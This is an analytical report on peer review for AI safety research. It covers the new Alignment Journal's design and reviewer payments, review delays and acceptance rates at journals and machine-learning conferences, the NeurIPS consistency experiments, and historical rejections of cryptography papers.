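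The philosopher argued in 2018 that funders could not tell novel science from nonsense if a field's immaturity excused it from assessment. Her critics could reasonably answer that they had never asked for such an exemption. People who disagree about which problems matter can still agree that a proof has a gap, that an experiment lacks a control condition or that a paper repeats work from 1985. They can also ask what result would make the researchers give up. These tests don't depend on any view about professors' careers, and the inventor fails them quickly.

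Saphra told Transformer that AI safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in academia, with no shortage of students. When academics avoided the whole subject, they could be expected to neglect good and bad agendas in much the same way. Now that they are looking for safety problems to work on, it is harder to blame fashion when they still ignore a particular agenda.

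## The view that the field should build its own review venues

Some AI safety researchers agree with the philosopher that new work needs referees, and with her critics that existing venues rarely find the right ones. They want the field to set up its own review venues. The most developed attempt is the Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors in October 2026. It focuses on the theory of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its managing editors are Jess Riedel, a research scientist at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, who used to work at Australia's national science agency.

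### The gap they see

Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, in *An Alignment Journal*, criticised every kind of venue that alignment researchers now use. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature and the problems behind it. Machine-learning conferences are quicker, but they favour short-term gains in what models can do and rely on rushed, weakly motivated reviewers. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't give authors a formal publication that would help their careers. Forum posts reach readers at once, but only the most popular are likely to get close criticism from experts.

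The complaint about forums dates back to at least 2022, when *Understanding AI alignment research* described researchers exchanging ideas on the Alignment Forum because it was faster, which left the literature scattered. The complaint about conferences is too broad, because they publish plenty of good safety research, as the founders acknowledge. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a 2025 progress report on the journal's forerunner, makes a narrower and more convincing complaint, that most safety work at conferences is experimental and concerns near-term problems, while abstract or long-term work has no good academic venue.

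According to the same report, some academics think alignment researchers are sloppy and keep reinventing old ideas, while some alignment researchers think academics are slow, obsessed with credentials and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers found substantial truth in many of these criticisms and wanted a venue where each side would have to read the other's work.

They chose a journal over a conference so that authors could submit at any time of year and editors could look for referees in other disciplines.

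### From submission to acceptance

Authors must post a preprint under their own names before they submit, so readers don't have to wait for the review. The journal makes exceptions for kinds of paper that the appropriate preprint server doesn't accept, such as unreviewed position papers, which arXiv rejects.

Papers that pass the editor's first screening go on the journal's homepage, where any researcher can volunteer to review one. SciPost Physics, a fairly new journal, already invites reports this way. The editor still picks the reviewers for their expertise, and will usually invite no more than one of the people the author suggests. One drawback is that when a paper disappears from the list without being published, everyone can guess that it was rejected.

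Under the plan from April 2026, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the author doesn't know who they are. The reviewers discuss the paper in private, so that a junior reviewer can criticise a senior author without fearing for a job. If the journal accepts the paper, it normally publishes the reviewers' names. If it rejects the paper, the reviewers stay anonymous, although the author may publish the exchange. The founders admit that a reviewer could still unfairly block a good paper and never be identified.

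The journal's most original feature is the reviewer abstract, now called a review summary (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026, *The Alignment Journal*). One reviewer writes a few paragraphs, to appear beside the author's abstract, on what the paper adds, what it assumes and who would benefit from reading it. Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree on the wording. This gives them some power to soften it, because a withdrawal at that stage would waste everybody's work.

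Authors and reviewers may use AI as they like but remain responsible for what they submit. The founders intend to give reviewers a report from a specialised AI service, costing about $30 a paper. Reviewers would see it only after submitting their own reviews, so that they don't all start from the same list of faults.

### Paying reviewers

The founders expect to pay most reviewers between $500 and $2,000. In one possible schedule, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices. An excellent review doubles that amount. The reviewer also gets $100 for each week they finish ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the summary.

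For a 20-page paper, the basic fee is $100 plus $400, or $500. A reviewer who delivers a standard review in three weeks, one week early, earns $600, including $100 for speed. If the review is excellent and arrives in two weeks, and the reviewer also writes the summary, the fee is $1,500: $1,000 for the review, $200 for speed and $300 for the summary. The $500 bonus for excellence equals the bonus for delivering five weeks early, so reviewers would have little to gain by rushing.

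Vines and Mudditt (2021) objected in *What's Wrong with Paying for Peer Review* that a fair fee is hard to set because reviews vary so much in length, quality and complexity. The page rate roughly accounts for length. Quality is harder to price because an editor has to decide whether a colleague's review was worth an extra $500, and the founders expect some reviewers to resent the decision.

There is little evidence that paying reviewers speeds them up much. NeuroDojo (2025), a science blog, discusses a trial by Cotton and colleagues that offered reviewers $250. The rate of completed reviews rose by 8%, and reviews arrived one day earlier on average. Their quality did not noticeably change, though editors had left about a third of them ungraded. The Alignment Journal would pay more than twice as much even for the standard review in the example, and it would reward speed and quality directly.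 It could get better results, but its founders are right to call the scheme an experiment that they may scrap.

A better reason to pay reviewers is that it could change who reviews. The Unjournal, which pays researchers to evaluate work in economics and policy, argues in *Why pay evaluators (reviewers)?* that unpaid reviewing is much less attractive to people without tenured university posts. Many AI safety researchers don't have such posts. Most government employees, including Summerfield and others at the UK AI Security Institute, can't accept the fee. The journal would let them send the money to a charity, which the founders concede is a much weaker incentive.

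### The trial at ODYSSEY

The organisers had already tried some of these ideas at ILIAD, their series of conferences on the mathematics of alignment. The first conference, in 2024, led to a collection of nine workshop papers. Publication took more than eight months, which the organisers called "silly". They had randomly assigned each submitter two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise.

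The organizers of the second conference, ODYSSEY, held in Berkeley in August 2025, aimed to finish reviews within two months. They offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 for writing the summary. Each paper had about 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 per review, so reviewing a paper cost about $850, including the summary.

The first reports came in promptly. After the conference, reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies, perhaps because the fee didn't depend on those answers. The organisers couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the conference's deadlines, and the trial had no unpaid group for comparison. It tested a promise of payment, since by April 2026 the organisers had not yet sent the money. They also hadn't asked the reviewers for their views on the payments.

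It is better evidence for the summaries. The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to argue over the wording, but there were very few arguments. Daniel Herrmann reviewed Abram Demski's paper on when an ideal decision-maker would trust its own later decisions. In his signed summary, he praised the paper's definition of a fair decision problem, but warned that its theorems need strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic". An anonymous reviewer of a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson called its main result a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results.

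In the summary, Herrmann judges the question separately from the proofs. That distinction mattered to Soares in 2016, and an acceptance alone can't convey it. NeurIPS also publishes its reviews of accepted papers, but a reader has to piece together the final opinion from several reports and replies. The organisers picked these examples to show the format's value, so the average summary may be less helpful.

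### The journal at its opening

Around September 2026 the journal announced eight senior editors, who decide its scholarly policy and hear appeals. They include Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Andrew Saxe, a neuroscientist at University College London, and Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist who works on safety at OpenAI. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and NTT Research have given smaller or non-cash support.

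Editors will judge whether a paper is correct and improves understanding of intelligent systems. It should also be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Its main claim has to matter beyond the particular model, dataset or benchmark. A theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong" can pass this test. The editors would like more negative results, such as proofs that a proposed guarantee is impossible.

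They will normally reject many kinds of papers without review. These include new benchmarks and datasets, tests of a model's abilities or tendencies that add no theory, and training methods judged mainly by their performance. They will also normally reject interpretability papers that only report what the researchers found inside a model, and position papers without a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

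Open submission began on schedule, and MacKinlay and colleagues announced it on 22 October. Before that, authors needed an invitation. The homepage lists four papers under review, at least three of them mainly about theorems. Two have no reviewers yet, another has one of the two it needs, and the fourth has two of three.

The homepage doesn't list any accepted papers, decisions or review times. The founders have promised to publish turnaround times, and they hope eventually to have papers out about a month after submission. The unfilled places suggest that finding reviewers may take much of that month.

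### Review on the forums

When the Alignment Forum opened in 2018, its creators wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum could now offer faster and more comprehensive peer review.

Advocates of separate venues were right about speed. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) drew 100 comments, far more responses than any referee process would produce. But evhub had written the original version for colleagues at Anthropic and already had a large audience. An unknown researcher's proof of a minor theorem might get no comments, and an editor would help mainly by getting two competent people to read it.

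LessWrong also has an annual review, in which users nominate posts from the previous calendar year, review them and vote on which were the most valuable. A prediction market, where people bet on future events, gave evhub's essay a 25% chance of finishing among the top fifty posts of 2025.

The annual review's delay is an advantage because after a year readers may know whether an idea led anywhere, which a referee has to guess. The ILIAD organisers once considered arranging second reviews of papers that later turned out to be important or faulty, but the plans for the journal mention only retrospective prizes, such as a paper of the year. A weakness of the annual review is that its voters are largely the people who made the posts popular to begin with. A high ranking shows that the community still valued a post a year later, but a university hiring committee would probably ignore it.

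### Friends reviewing friends

The journal could have the same weakness if its reviewers come from the same few organisations as its authors. Josefa Ros Velasco (2026) gives an example from another small field in *When the Best Home for a Paper Is Not the Highest-Ranked Journal*. In 2021 she co-founded the Journal of Boredom Studies as the journal of a society she had also created. When the journal applies to major indexing databases, they are concerned that many of its authors belong to that society. She replies that scholars in a young field naturally know each other, and that this is how new communities grow.

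She is right that the overlap is unavoidable at first, but it can still do harm, as it did in the ape-language research. The Alignment Journal's board is broader than AI safety's reputation suggests, but senior editors usually leave individual papers to others, so the choice of reviewers matters more. Self-nomination will mostly attract people who already follow the journal.

The founders' better idea is to use language models to find suitable reviewers in fields that alignment researchers never cite. Standard search tools learn from citations, so they have trouble connecting two groups that work on the same problem under different names. The journal will normally name the reviewers of accepted papers, so outsiders will be able to count how many come from other fields, though only for those papers and not for rejected ones.

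Philanthropic funding is a lesser worry. The founders feared that academics would see the fees as another way for researchers to pocket donors' money, but at ODYSSEY they offered the same fee for positive and negative reviews, which removes the most obvious incentive to review favourably. An editor might still choose friends for well-paid work. The organisers are wary of money from AI companies, but one senior editor leads a team at Google DeepMind and some advisers work there or at OpenAI. In April the organisers had not settled their conflict-of-interest policy, and they need one before an editor handles a paper about their own employer's safety method.

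Cost will limit how far the model can spread. The founders think about $3,000 a paper is reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. A small journal can afford that, but at the same rate, reviewing every paper submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 would have cost about $65 million.

### What the scope leaves out

Most current safety research is experimental, and the journal will reject much of it. This is deliberate. The ILIAD organisers said they generally avoided subjects that other journals already reviewed well, such as almost all of interpretability. The journal is close to ideal for agent foundations, because it explicitly invites papers on the subject and researchers who work on it can no longer say that nobody is qualified to referee their papers.

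The venue will do less to address the problems that Summerfield and colleagues found in experiments on scheming. Rigorous studies of misalignment in leading models are welcome, and so are refutations of published results. But a team that reran a well-known experiment with a milder instruction and got roughly the same result would have trouble meeting the requirement for a conceptual advance. Early in 2026 the organisers said they did not yet plan to support replications, because they wanted a narrow, theoretical scope at the start. Such checks are badly needed, but they are dull to read, and conferences that prize originality don't much want them either.

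### Earning a reputation

A new journal also has to attract good papers before it has a reputation. The Alignment Journal is archival, so an author who publishes a paper there can't also publish it at NeurIPS. That may not matter to a tenured professor, but it is a considerable risk for a doctoral student who needs a job in two years, and who may sensibly send the journal a second-best paper.

The Journal of Boredom Studies still faces doubts from indexing databases five years after it was founded. Quantum, a physics journal the organisers admire, has had ten years to build its reputation. Distill, an online machine-learning journal known for its beautiful presentation, also inspired the organisers, but it has shut down. If AI develops as quickly as many in the field expect, five or ten years is an awkwardly long time to wait for people to trust a journal's approval.

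The signed summaries could be useful much sooner. A funder who trusts a particular logician can rely on that logician's published opinion of a paper, whatever the journal's reputation. Open Philanthropy's critics had no such opinion to examine in 2018.

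## How long formal review takes

The founders of the Alignment Journal hope to publish papers about a month after submission. Hardly any journal in any field is that fast. Björk and Solomon found that papers took an average of 6.4 months to be accepted and another 5.8 months to be published, or slightly more than a year in total. Machine-learning conferences decide within three to five months, but they reject about three-quarters of papers, so resubmitting can account for much of a paper's total delay.

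### Journals across the sciences

Björk and Solomon compared the dates printed on 2,700 papers, the last 20 that each of 135 journals published in 2012. Chemistry and biomedicine journals took under five months on average to accept a paper, mathematics journals about eight, and business and economics journals almost eleven. Typesetting and waiting for space in an issue then added another four to eight months.

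Field accounted for only 12% of the variation in how long papers waited for acceptance, differences between journals for 29%, and differences between papers in the same journal for 56%. Within a journal, the standard deviation was about four months. Some referees are late, and some authors take much longer than others to revise. An evaluator can therefore infer very little about a paper from the fact that it has been at a journal for a year.

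The study has no category for computer science, which limits its use for AI safety. It also leaves out earlier rejections, so if two journals take ten months to reject a paper and a third accepts it in five, the study records five months.

Newer figures show similar differences between fields. The publishing analyst Christos Petrou looked at journals from twelve large publishers in 2022 and found that biochemists waited about two months for acceptance and economists about seven. Journals of similar standing in the same field also differed widely. In biochemistry, only the most prestigious 5% of journals were slower than the rest, by about a month, so Petrou suspects that selectivity is usually an excuse for a slow workflow. Researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno, examined nearly 8 million biomedical articles. Review typically took 90 days for papers by all-male teams and 99 for papers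 by all-female teams, according to AcademicJobs' *Peer Review Gender Gap*.

Phillips and Horn's *Review and Publication Times Across Journals Publishing on Health Policy* compared 57 journals using the journals' own figures, though nine published none. It found that the full process took between 5.6 and 11.9 months. The median time to a first decision was 3 days at highly selective journals and 13 days at the others, presumably because editors at selective journals reject so many papers without sending them to referees. A paper that does go to referees will wait far longer than 3 days for a decision.

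Referees for PLOS ONE don't judge a paper's importance, but the journal doesn't seem to accept papers much faster than others do. Its average time to acceptance peaked at 221 days in January 2023 and then settled at about 180, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Reading the Leaves of Publishing Speed* (2025). The later figure is close to the average that Björk and Solomon found for journals in general. Dropping the test of importance should still spare some authors a second or third submission, which probably saves more time than faster refereeing would.

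Editors also have more trouble finding referees than they used to. Silverchair's *Everyone in scholarly publishing has heard the warning*, which draws on eight years of data from the company's manuscript system, reports that editors now send an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review, nearly twice as many as in 2018. For every 100 invitations, they spend a combined 407 days waiting for people who eventually refuse or never answer.

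### How economics became slow

Economics has the best historical records, and they show that review in a field can slow down without anyone deciding that it should. The average review time at five leading economics journals rose from 8.7 months in 1970 to 20.7 months in 1999, according to Björk and Solomon's summary of Glenn Ellison's work.

Ellison (2002), in *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process*, found that lazy referees explained only a small part of the slowdown. At Econometrica, the average time to a first response was almost the same in the late 1990s as in the late 1970s. But authors were revising their papers more. Old index cards at the Quarterly Journal of Economics showed an average of 0.6 revisions per paper in 1960 and about two in the late 1990s. A senior economist told Ellison that he would once have been embarrassed to list a request for revisions on his CV, because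 it meant something had been wrong with the paper.

Ellison tested several explanations for the increase against data on more than 5,000 papers. Longer papers with more authors might account for a couple of months, and fiercer competition for space in the top journals for three or four, but most of the increase remained unexplained. His companion paper, *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing* (2002), proposed that it came from a gradual change in what referees thought was normal. In its model, papers vary in the importance of their main idea and in their polish, which covers everything else, such as robustness checks, extensions and discussion of earlier work. Authors can improve only the polish after submission. Referees learn the standard partly from the reports on their own papers, and because they slightly overrate those papers, they think the standard is higher than it is. They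 apply this higher standard to other people's papers, but editors still have to fill the journal, so they accept some heavily polished papers with modest ideas. The referees conclude that polish must matter more than they had thought, and they ask for more of it next time.

The model is hard to test, but a young field should take it seriously because its referees will also learn from one another what a proper paper looks like. The same paper shows that computer science journals slowed down too. Between 1975 and 1999, the average time from first submission to final resubmission rose from 10.4 to 21 months at the Journal of the ACM, a leading journal for theorists, and from 6.9 to 13.6 months at IEEE Transactions on Information Theory.

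*Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2022) found that papers published in top economics journals in 2012 and 2013 had taken more than two years on average to be accepted. The average was slightly over one year at three leading journals in political science and psychology, and six months at Nature and the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. By 2020 the figures had barely changed. One economics paper took seven years and five months to be accepted.

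Authors were responsible for much of the wait. For papers with a middling wait, the journal and the authors each held the paper for about ten months. For the slowest papers, the journal held it for 18 months and the authors for 26. Hadavand and colleagues also found that papers that went through more rounds of review got more citations, but among papers with the same number of rounds, those that took longer were not cited more.

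The Quarterly Journal of Economics reversed the trend toward slower reviews after changing its editorial staff in 1991. Its average review time fell from 22 months in 1990 to under 12 in 1997. The new editors answered authors sooner and handled many revisions without going back to referees. A new AI safety journal could adopt both practices from the start.

### Conferences and journals in machine learning

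Conferences are faster because they have fixed dates. ICLR set a paper deadline of 25 September 2026 for its 2027 meeting and planned to announce decisions 82 days later, on 16 December. That is close to Marius Hobbhahn's figure of three months. NeurIPS took twenty weeks in 2026.

The main machine-learning conferences accept about a quarter of submissions. Most of the counts in the table are the conferences' own. Those for ICLR 2025 come from a fact sheet by ICLR (2026), and those for ICLR 2026 from ICLR's retrospective on that year's review. ICML (2026) and NeurIPS supplied their own counts, except those for ICML 2025, which come from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, a page on a site that tracks conference statistics.

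| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 11,603 | 3,704 | 32% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 27% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 25% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 27% |

ICML's submissions doubled from 2025 to 2026 and its acceptance rate hardly moved, but its standard may still have changed. If the extra submissions were mostly weak, a decent paper had a better chance of acceptance in 2026, unless overload made reviewers' decisions more random.

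Journals in machine learning can be about as quick as the conferences. Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), which started in 2022, accepts submissions all year and has no quota. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) gives a median of 97 days from submission to decision for papers of conference length, compared with 126 days at NeurIPS that year. The older Journal of Machine Learning Research (JMLR), whose papers are often much longer, took more than 200 days in 2021 to produce its first reviews and recommendation. TMLR accepted 51% of everything it received in 2024, or 69% excluding papers that authors withdrew or editors rejected without review.

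TMLR is still slower than it tells authors to expect. The journal's guidelines allow up to five weeks between the third review and the decision. Robertson (2026), in *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, found a median of 45 days across 4,865 papers, with more than four in five over the limit. A long wait was at most a weak sign of rejection. The journal rejected 27% of the papers with the shortest waits and about 30% of those that waited 75 to 100 days.

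The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) is far more selective. Its *Transparent Publishing* (2026) reports an overall acceptance rate of 10.6% for 2025 and a rate of 56.3% for papers that survive the first two weeks. So the editors summarily reject roughly four papers in five within those two weeks. Accepted papers take almost ten months on average, including a possible revision.

### More papers than reviewers can read

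Conferences were already struggling to find enough competent reviewers before AI systems could write plausible papers, and the problem is now much worse. At its 2026 conference, ICLR used software to look for references to papers that don't exist. At least three people checked each suspicious case, and the chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed fake reference. Two programs also looked for reviews written entirely by a language model, and the organisers passed the results to the area chairs.

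Halfway through the same conference's discussion period, someone extracted the names of authors and reviewers from the submission system and published them. Reports of threats and attempted collusion followed. The organisers reset every score to what it had been before the authors replied, froze the discussion and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to guess how the discussion would have ended. The overall pattern of acceptances looked normal, but an author who had just persuaded a sceptical reviewer lost any resulting increase in score and had to rely on the new chair to notice that the reviewer had changed their mind.

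For 2027, ICLR limits each author to 20 papers, only one of which may have no author qualified to review for the conference. About a fifth of the 2026 submissions had no such author, and the organisers rejected a quarter of these without full review. Reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by programme committee members, although some were excellent. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, limits authors to 12 papers in 2027, or three if they have never had a paper accepted at one of the main machine-learning conferences.

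These limits are sensible, but they most restrict outsiders, who make up much of a new field. A small safety institute whose staff have published only on forums can now submit one paper a year to ICLR, unless it finds a co-author who qualifies. ICLR's organisers admit that the rule may tempt established researchers to put their names on work they didn't do, and may constrain people who have published mainly in other disciplines.

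STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, has gone further. It adopted experimental rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Its program committee explained the rules in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Authors may submit at most five papers, and the conference publishes the submissions under their names. Each paper must come with a video of an author explaining it. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

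The previous two editions had drawn about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the conference's public list had 1,665. The total rose despite the limit of five, though it might have risen more without the limit. arXiv has also begun to limit submissions.

The most useful change for an evaluator is that more of the process is now public. ICLR has always put authors' names on papers after review, including rejected and withdrawn papers, and STOC does so from the start. If a group has no conference papers, an evaluator can check whether it ever submitted any to these two conferences, and can read the reviews of any it sent to ICLR. A video also helps, because an author who can't explain the central step of a proof on camera gives the evaluator a reason for doubt that wouldn't show up in a list of publications.

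### Two committees, one set of papers

Formal review can be unreliable as well as slow. NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent its decisions are by having two separate committees judge the same papers.

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees independently review the same 166 submissions, about a tenth of the total. Both committees accepted 22 of these papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed about the other 43. Each committee accepted 43 or 44 papers, so each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

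If the committees had chosen papers at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the papers the other accepted. They agreed clearly more often than that, but much less often than most authors would have hoped. Rejections looked more consistent, since each committee rejected about 82% of the papers the other rejected. But most of that agreement comes from the low acceptance rate, because choosing at random would have produced 74%.

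The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received about five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin et al., 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the conference had rerun its review. So growth had not made the process noticeably more arbitrary, at least up to 2021. Nobody has published a comparable test since submissions passed 20,000 and language models began writing reviews. The researchers also warned that accepting a smaller share of papers would make decisions more arbitrary, because it is harder to rank good papers against each other than to separate them from bad ones.

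In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the 2014 papers and estimated that about half the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. They found no link between higher scores and more citations seven years later among the accepted papers, but did find one among the rejected papers they could trace. The reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at picking out the best ones. Papers can gain citations by being fashionable, so this doesn't prove that the reviewers misjudged quality. Still, review scores are unlikely to help a funder much in finding the rare outstanding project.

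The papers in the 2014 and 2021 experiments came from all of machine learning, so we can't tell from the results whether reviewers would disagree more about work from a young field whose standards they don't share, or agree to reject it.

### What rejection adds to the wait

Few studies follow a paper through all its rejections, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the total time. Suppose each attempt has a 25% chance of acceptance and takes five months, including the wait for the next deadline. A paper will then need an average of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 attempts, or 20 months. The chance of four rejections in a row is 0.75⁴, or about 32%.

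A minority of very long waits pulls up the average. More than half of papers are accepted within three submissions, or 15 months, but one in ten still hasn't been accepted after eight submissions and 40 months.

The conference calendar allows roughly one attempt every five months. An author could make three attempts a year by submitting to NeurIPS in May, ICLR in September and ICML in January. But NeurIPS announced its 2026 decisions on 24 September, six days after ICLR's deadline for abstracts and one day before its deadline for papers. Authors who hadn't submitted an abstract to ICLR by then had to wait for ICML, whose deadline is 22 January 2027, according to Huang, Mairal and colleagues in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*. That is more than eight months after they submitted to NeurIPS.

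The other assumptions are more doubtful. The calculation assumes that authors never give up, never improve the paper and never try an easier venue, and that every paper has the same 25% chance of acceptance each time, however often reviewers have rejected it. But rejected papers are weaker on average than new ones.

In the 2014 experiment, a paper that one committee had rejected had only about a 17% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 26% for all papers. The results are close to what would happen if half of all submissions had a 50% chance of acceptance at each attempt and the other half had no chance. For 166 papers, that would give about 21 double acceptances, 41 or 42 disagreements and 104 double rejections. The actual numbers were 22, 43 and 101. Other mixtures would fit the data too, but this one is easy to work with.

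Under this mixture, a new paper still has a 25% chance of acceptance, but the chance drops to 17% after one rejection, 10% after two and 3% after four. About 53% of papers remain unaccepted after four attempts, compared with 32% in the simple calculation. The better half of the papers need only two attempts on average, or ten months, and the rest are never accepted. Four rejections, which are just bad luck in the simple calculation, here reduce the probability that a paper belongs to the better half from 50% to about 6%.

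Revision, by contrast, shortens the wait. If authors use each set of reviews to raise their chance of acceptance by ten percentage points, from 25% to 35% and so on, the average wait falls to about 13 months and only 12% of papers are still unaccepted after four attempts. Both effects probably apply to most real papers, since reviewers reject the weaker ones more often and authors then improve some of them.

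Estimates for journals also vary widely. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithm Improves Peer Review Process* (2026), which models how authors choose where to submit, cites one finding that most papers are accepted at the first or second attempt and another, by the economist Ofer Azar, that the average paper needs three to six. At each attempt, the first response takes about 13 weeks. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025) simulated authors who start with the best journals and work their way down. The median time to acceptance was about 30 months, compared with 23 months for papers that a top journal accepted at the first attempt. These results depend on the model's settings, but they suggest that journal authors can wait at least as long as the 20 months in the conference calculation.

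It is therefore ordinary for an AI safety paper to have been public for a year and a half without being accepted. A group's whole record is much stronger evidence. If a group has submitted five papers four times each and none has been accepted, the chance of such bad luck is about 0.3% in the simple calculation, and only about 4% even in the mixture, where half of all papers have no chance of acceptance. Either the papers are worse than the average submission, or the reviewers object to something that all five have in common.

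## How long computer science took to accept ideas it later valued

Referees rejected some excellent computer science papers, but persistent authors usually got them published within three years. The longest waits had other causes, such as an author who stopped trying or a lack of computers fast enough to test the idea. Researchers who defend a neglected agenda often cite famous rejections, some of which are unusually well documented because the people involved kept the letters or sat on the committees.

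### Public-key cryptography

In autumn 1974 Ralph Merkle, an undergraduate at Berkeley, proposed a project for his computer security course. He wanted a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listened to everything they sent. At the time, cryptographers assumed the two would first have to share a key secretly, for example by courier.

In Merkle's *Secure Communications Over Insecure Channels*, one person sends another N puzzles. Each puzzle takes about N steps to solve and contains a different key and an identifying number. The recipient solves one puzzle at random and announces its number, so both people know which key to use. An eavesdropper can't tell which puzzle contains that number and has to solve about half of them on average, or roughly N²/2 steps. If N is a million, the two partners each do about a million steps and the eavesdropper about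 half a trillion.

The lecturer rejected the proposal and showed little interest in a shorter version, so Merkle dropped the course, as he recalls in *Public-Key Cryptography*. Another Berkeley academic, Bob Fabry, immediately saw its value and told Merkle to publish it and "win fame and fortune". Merkle submitted it to Communications of the ACM in August 1975.

In a rejection letter that survives, the editor, Susan Graham (1975), wrote in October that she could not publish the manuscript "in its present form". She enclosed a report from an experienced cryptographer, who found the paper outside the mainstream of the subject and warned that sending key information in the clear was extremely dangerous. Merkle's main claim was that people could do this safely. Graham was also bothered that he cited no earlier work, though he knew of none to cite. She also asked why N² steps would deter an enemy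 who could set many code-breakers to work on the puzzles at the same time. This was a very good question, because a rich government could carry out half a trillion steps, and today's schemes give the eavesdropper a far harder task.

Merkle revised the paper and stayed with the same journal, because publication there would preserve his original submission date. The paper came out in April 1978, 32 months after he submitted it, and Graham was one of the two editors named at the top. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published their own, more practical method in 1976, and other researchers had built on it by the time Merkle's paper appeared. Cryptographers working for the British government had found the main ideas even earlier but kept them secret until 1997.

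Other academics took up cryptography quickly once they could read about it. The field had its own yearly conference, Crypto, by 1981. A number theory course at Berkeley ended that year with the new cryptography papers, according to *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, Goldwasser's talk about her student days there.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Shafi Goldwasser later helped invent the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a prover convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In one of her examples, the prover claims that a number y is a square modulo N, meaning that squaring some number x and dividing by N leaves the remainder y. The prover knows x and wants to keep it secret.

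To prove that y has a square root x without revealing x, the prover picks a random number r, squares it and sends the remainder, z. The checker then tosses a coin and asks for a square root of either z or z times y. An honest prover can supply either one, since the answers are r and r times x. If y has no square root, z and z times y can't both have one, so a cheat gets caught at least half the time in each round. After twenty rounds, a cheat has less than a one in a million chance of escaping detection. Each answer looks like a random number when seen alone, so the checker learns nothing about x.

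Goldwasser says conferences rejected four versions of this work between 1983 and 1985 before accepting the fifth. Her co-author Silvio Micali also wrote that all conferences had "systematically rejected" zero-knowledge proofs, in a note that Crépeau (1996) printed in his *Guest Editor's Introduction* to a special issue of the Journal of Cryptology. The theorist Richard Lipton (2016) names STOC and FOCS, the field's other leading conference, as the ones that rejected it. STOC published the work in 1985, with Charles Rackoff as the third author.

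However, the paper changed over its five submissions. The first version, "Proofs with untrusted oracles", presented the idea largely as a way to compare how hard different functions are to compute. The second proposed a new class of decision problems. Only the later titles mention information or knowledge, and Goldwasser says the definitions improved along the way, so some of the early rejections may have been reasonable. She also says that she would never submit a paper five times today, which she thinks is a pity because resubmitting worked.

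Other researchers were excited about the work well before any committee was. Lipton's co-blogger remembers people at a conference in Sweden in August 1983 telling everyone about it. After publication it spread very fast. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, extended the method from a few problems in number theory to every statement that has a short, easily checked proof, assuming secure encryption exists. In 1986 Blum presented both results in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, at the International Congress of Mathematicians. The journal version of the original paper, by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), came out three years later.

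Authors can also cause long delays. Micali, Rackoff and Michael Fischer had a related paper accepted at the Eurocrypt conference in 1984, and Micali gave the talk. The three then kept arguing about how to write it up and never delivered a text for the proceedings. Many researchers cited it anyway, and Crépeau printed it in 1996.

### Quantum cryptography

In the late 1960s Stephen Wiesner, a physics student at Columbia University, worked out how to make banknotes that nobody could forge. Each note would carry a string of particles, such as photons, each in one of four states. Two of the states give a definite result under one kind of measurement, and the other two give a definite result under a second kind. The bank would know which measurement to use for each particle. A forger would have to guess, and a wrong guess would give a random result and destroy the original state.

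IEEE Transactions on Information Theory rejected Wiesner's paper once, and Wiesner then shelved it, according to Gilles Brassard, who later worked with him. The paper was published in 1983, in a newsletter for theorists. Aaronson (2021), in *Stephen Wiesner (1942-2021)*, first repeats the popular story that journals kept rejecting it for almost fifteen years, then corrects it with what Brassard told him. Brassard (2006), in *Brief History of Quantum Cryptography*, suspects that the referees couldn't follow a physicist's technical language, but he calls this an educated guess.

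Referees might also have objected that Wiesner offered no rigorous proof of security. Three researchers published the first such proof in 2012, showing that a forger trying to turn one note into two succeeds with probability at most (3/4)ⁿ, where n is the number of particles in the note.

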